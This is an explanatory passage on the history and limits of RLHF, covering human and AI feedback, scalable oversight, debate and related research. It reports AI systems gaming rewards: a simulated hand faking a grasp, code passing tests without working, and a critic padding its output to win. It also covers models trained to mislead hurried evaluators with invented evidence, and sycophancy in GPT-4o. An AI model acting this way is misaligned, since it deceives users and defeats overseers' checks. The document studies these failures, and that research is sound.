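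A month later, Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff including Amodei and Brown, described a similar assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers talked with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the worse one in training. The two aims conflicted. A reward model trained on only one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both sets could handle both.

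Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly every week on fresh comparisons, a slower version of the ongoing feedback used in the 2017 paper. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though the researchers warned against treating this as a measure of real-world performance.

They also found a way to detect reward hacking without asking people again. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one model and scored it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was exploiting errors specific to that model. For much of training, the gain in reward was also roughly proportional to the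 square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the assistant had moved from the starting model, so doubling the gain meant about quadrupling the divergence.

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT later that year and said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected data. Trainers wrote the examples by playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed this partly on over-optimisation and partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. This bias had already appeared in the summarising work. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model picked the better version 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people.

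### How the method got its name

The 2017, 2018 and 2019 papers all have "human preferences" in their titles, while the 2020 summarising paper has "human feedback". Phrases close to "reinforcement learning from human feedback" had already appeared in the earlier papers, but as descriptions of other work. Christiano and colleagues used "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" for earlier systems such as TAMER, and Ibarz and colleagues used "deep RL from human feedback" for somebody else's work.

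In December 2021, the Anthropic paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" and cited the 2017 paper for it. This is an early use, though not necessarily the first. The InstructGPT paper did the same in March 2022 and also cited the 2020 summarising work. Anthropic used the full phrase in a paper title that April, and the ChatGPT announcement later introduced it to a much wider public.

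In a 2022 forum discussion, one commenter thought the R in RLHF should stand for "reward", because the hard part is turning human feedback into an objective, which can then be optimised without reinforcement learning. Another searched Google and found 564 results for the acronym with "reinforcement learning" and none with "reward learning".

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour's group and another group introduced independently in 2011. Kaufmann and colleagues write that "RLHF" began as another name for the same idea but has since become broader. In their usage, the older term covers relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also covers numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. They acknowledge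 that other researchers define the terms differently. By their definition, TAMER would seem to count as RLHF too, although it came eight years before the 2017 paper usually credited with originating RLHF.

Kaufmann and colleagues also state that the 2017 paper used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning". This appears to be a mistake, at least for the preprint, where the phrase occurs only in titles in the reference list. The main text uses "reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings" and "reinforcement learning from preferences", although the paper's ideas are continuous with those of the older field.

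### Human comparisons beside newer methods

The name now covers methods that leave out parts of the 2017 algorithm. Kaufmann and colleagues include methods that train a policy directly on human judgements, without a reward model, and they note renewed interest in these for language models. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which dates from 2023. It builds on the penalty for drifting. As Ziegler and colleagues noted, the policy that earns the highest penalised reward has the form

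π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β).

Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so c(x) cancels out. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward model in the 2017 formula, and ordinary supervised training on the comparisons adjusts the policy directly. This is simpler, and the commenter who doubted that reinforcement learning was essential had a point. But in its basic form the method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new behaviour that training produces.

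AI feedback still uses comparisons, but a language model makes them instead of a person, picking the better of two answers according to written principles. Anthropic adopted this method to judge harmlessness in late 2022, while still relying on people to judge helpfulness.

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward without human comparisons, by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code. OpenAI wrote in its ChatGPT announcement that reinforcement learning had "currently no source of truth", and these checks provide one for such tasks. They have become central to training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A prominent example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. In a sense this is a return to the written reward functions that the 2017 method was meant to replace, and it brings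 back their weakness, since code can pass the tests without solving the problem.

Human judgement is most useful where no such check exists. Askell and colleagues found that learning from preferences clearly beat imitation when answers varied by degree, as summaries do, but made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong. Bai and colleagues likewise expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are easy to express as a choice but hard to write as a rule. Tone and helpfulness are examples. AI companies seldom publish how much of each kind of feedback they use, so readers cannot tell from the label "RLHF" how many of a current model's comparisons came from people.

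## Whether human comparisons can oversee more capable systems

In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a failure that the method could not correct by itself. An agent that was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand instead moved the hand between the camera and the object, which only looked like a grasp on video.

The algorithm had worked as designed. The judges saw only the video, so they chose the clip that looked more like a grasp. The reward model learned to predict those choices, and the agent learned to do whatever the reward model scored highly. A fake grasp that looks as good as a real one earns as much reward, and it is probably easier to learn. Asking the same people for more comparisons would not have helped, because they would have kept making the same mistake.

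OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. This fixed the problem only because the researchers had already noticed the trick and a simple visual aid could expose it. Someone comparing two long computer programs may not know what kind of flaw to look for. This is scalable oversight in its second, harder sense, where people cannot judge the work unaided.

### What more comparisons can fix

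The robot hand exploited a mistake by the judges. A policy can also exploit the reward model's errors in predicting the judges' preferences, as the summarising models did when their predicted reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at earning a high score from the reward model, but the score no longer tracks what users want.

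More comparisons reduce these prediction errors, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a search for the best of many possible answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers lies, on average, at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, so each further improvement takes many more answers to find. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. In the simplest case, where every answer is relevant to every prompt, this gives a limit on the improvement:

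gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed between the trained model and the starting model. If K is large enough not to matter, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.77σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.16σ, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by 37 percent. The formula also suggests that K should grow only with the logarithm of M, because letting the model drift further risks over-optimisation.

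To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, a square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain achieved, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

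The experiment used comparisons collected in advance, which the 2017 paper had warned against. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines the alternative of retraining the reward model as the policy changes. In its simulations, over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

Both studies used synthetic feedback, so the judge was right by definition. If the judge made mistakes, more comparisons would only produce a more accurate model of those mistakes.

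### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models fail the way the robot hand did. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with standard methods and did nothing to encourage deception. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

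Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a good deal:

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: comparisons by chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading: human judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
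| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first row is closest to the 2017 method because the reward model there learned from people's choices between two answers. The programming reward involved no human feedback. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests.

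After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

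The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in the three minutes allowed. The people who originally decided the correct answers had no time limit. The reading results therefore show what happens when careful judgement is scarce, which is the first sense of scalable oversight. They do not show that people were incapable of judging the answers. They are still relevant to commercial chatbots, because companies collect a lot of feedback from users who spend a minute or less on it.

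### Flattery

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or endorses their mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias of this kind in the comparisons grows during training. They start from the policy that earns the highest reward after the penalty for drifting, whose strength is β. Suppose that a user states a false belief, that all the answers agreeing with it get the same score, and that all the answers correcting it score lower by g. Then

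new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(g/β).

If the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. With g = 0.1 and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 2.72, so the model then agrees about 40 percent of the time. A model that almost never agreed before training would hardly change.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models have this bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so learning from comparisons does not always encourage flattery.

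They suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person may hold the false belief. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own prompts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new ratings, along with other changes, had probably contributed by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

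OpenAI's tests before the release had much the same weakness as the training. As with the robot hand, the model had learned to get people's approval, so their approval was a poor check on it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well.

Later experiments give an idea of how strongly people prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6 percent of the time. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best,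 but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

More flattery does not always win more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly disagreed. It scored 81.9 percent when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 percent with no special instructions and 8.7 percent when told to be highly sycophantic. About 400 people each used one version to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. Since the conversations concerned opinions and writing style, the study does not show that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

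### Three ways to help the judge

Authors of the 2017 paper did not expect unaided human judgement to be enough for long. In 2018 they were involved in three proposals that keep the idea of training on human evaluations but give the human help from AI:

- **Amplification**, from Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round.
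- **Debate**, from Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. Both train to win, in the hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose.
- **Recursive reward modelling**, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A user trains an agent on a task they can judge, using a reward model as in 2017. That agent then helps the user to judge a second agent on a harder task, and so on.

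Leike, Martic, Legg and colleagues said that success was not guaranteed. Their proposal assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. They acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but thought that also asking for an explanation would usually make checking the easier task again.

Christiano later admitted that he had misjudged when such methods would become useful. He had expected debate and splitting up questions to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but the models had to be about a hundred times larger. He thought this misjudgment was the basis of the best argument that the early work had achieved little, which is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with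 small models.

### Does debate make judges more accurate?

In 2022, short debates between people did not make human judges more accurate at answering questions about a text. In later studies, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a test without hidden texts. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was true half the time, accuracy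 did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after).

This is encouraging for debate, but 57.6 percent is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The judges started below 50 percent partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Combining several judges' weighted votes raised accuracy further, to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also wrote that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not statistically significant.

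Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), was more favourable to AI judges. With debate, those given the personas of particular people were 78.5 percent accurate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. Debate also improved the human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, but people who already held mainstream beliefs, and presumably needed the least help, gained the most.

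Debate is harder to use for training, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems while a second copy criticised its solutions. A weaker AI model judged which was right, without seeing the correct answers. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

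Without a critic, the judge's approval of the solver's answers kept rising while their accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer but raised the peak only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The stability is probably more useful than the higher peak, because people can't tell when to stop training if they don't know the correct answers.

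Even this depended on a word limit for the critic. Without it, the criticisms grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length, much as ChatGPT's trainers had. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict what the players can do. No people acted as judges in this experiment, so it does not show whether debate training would also protect human judges.

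There is also some evidence that debate gets less reliable as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

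### Did the work help safety?

The slow progress on these remedies matters to a dispute over whether developing RLHF was a good idea. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the work by arguing that it is hard to study the more difficult alignment problems productively before somebody has implemented the basic solutions. He thought few researchers would work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody had built RLHF or observed the flaw.

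Critics had objected that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that RLHF also makes these problems easier to study, since researchers can train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results. Later work supports him. Wen and colleagues used roughly this method with hurried evaluators as the weak judges, and Kenton and colleagues used it with a weak AI judge.

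Another objection was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so leads to dangerous systems sooner. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and shortened the time until powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the online forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he thought had removed a commercial bottleneck by making chatbots less likely to say things that embarrassed their makers.

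Christiano thought that ordinary training on well-written dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's popularity mainly to its conversational format, its easy access and improvements since GPT-3 that the public had not noticed. The InstructGPT results partly support Habryka, since judges clearly preferred the model trained on comparisons to one trained only on written examples. But they do not show that a model trained only on examples would have failed as a product.

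Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about how much investment ChatGPT had attracted than about how much it had sped up AI. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to it. Christiano estimated that the release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. They differed mainly because Habryka assumed this money would speed up general AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, since more of it would go directly towards that goal. He called the multiplier a guess, and neither man had data to settle the question. He also gave more weight to the chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the 2017 paper's share would be smaller, especially if Christiano was right that others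 would have developed RLHF anyway.

Stephen Casper and colleagues, who reviewed more than 250 papers on RLHF's problems in 2023, raised concerns about how companies had used the method. They noted that Christiano had described RLHF as a basic solution on the way to more robust ones. In their view, it had instead undergone "a sort of 'capabilities capture'", contributing more visibly to AI's capabilities than to its safety. They recommended that companies combine it with other safety techniques and disclose enough about large training runs for auditors to check them.
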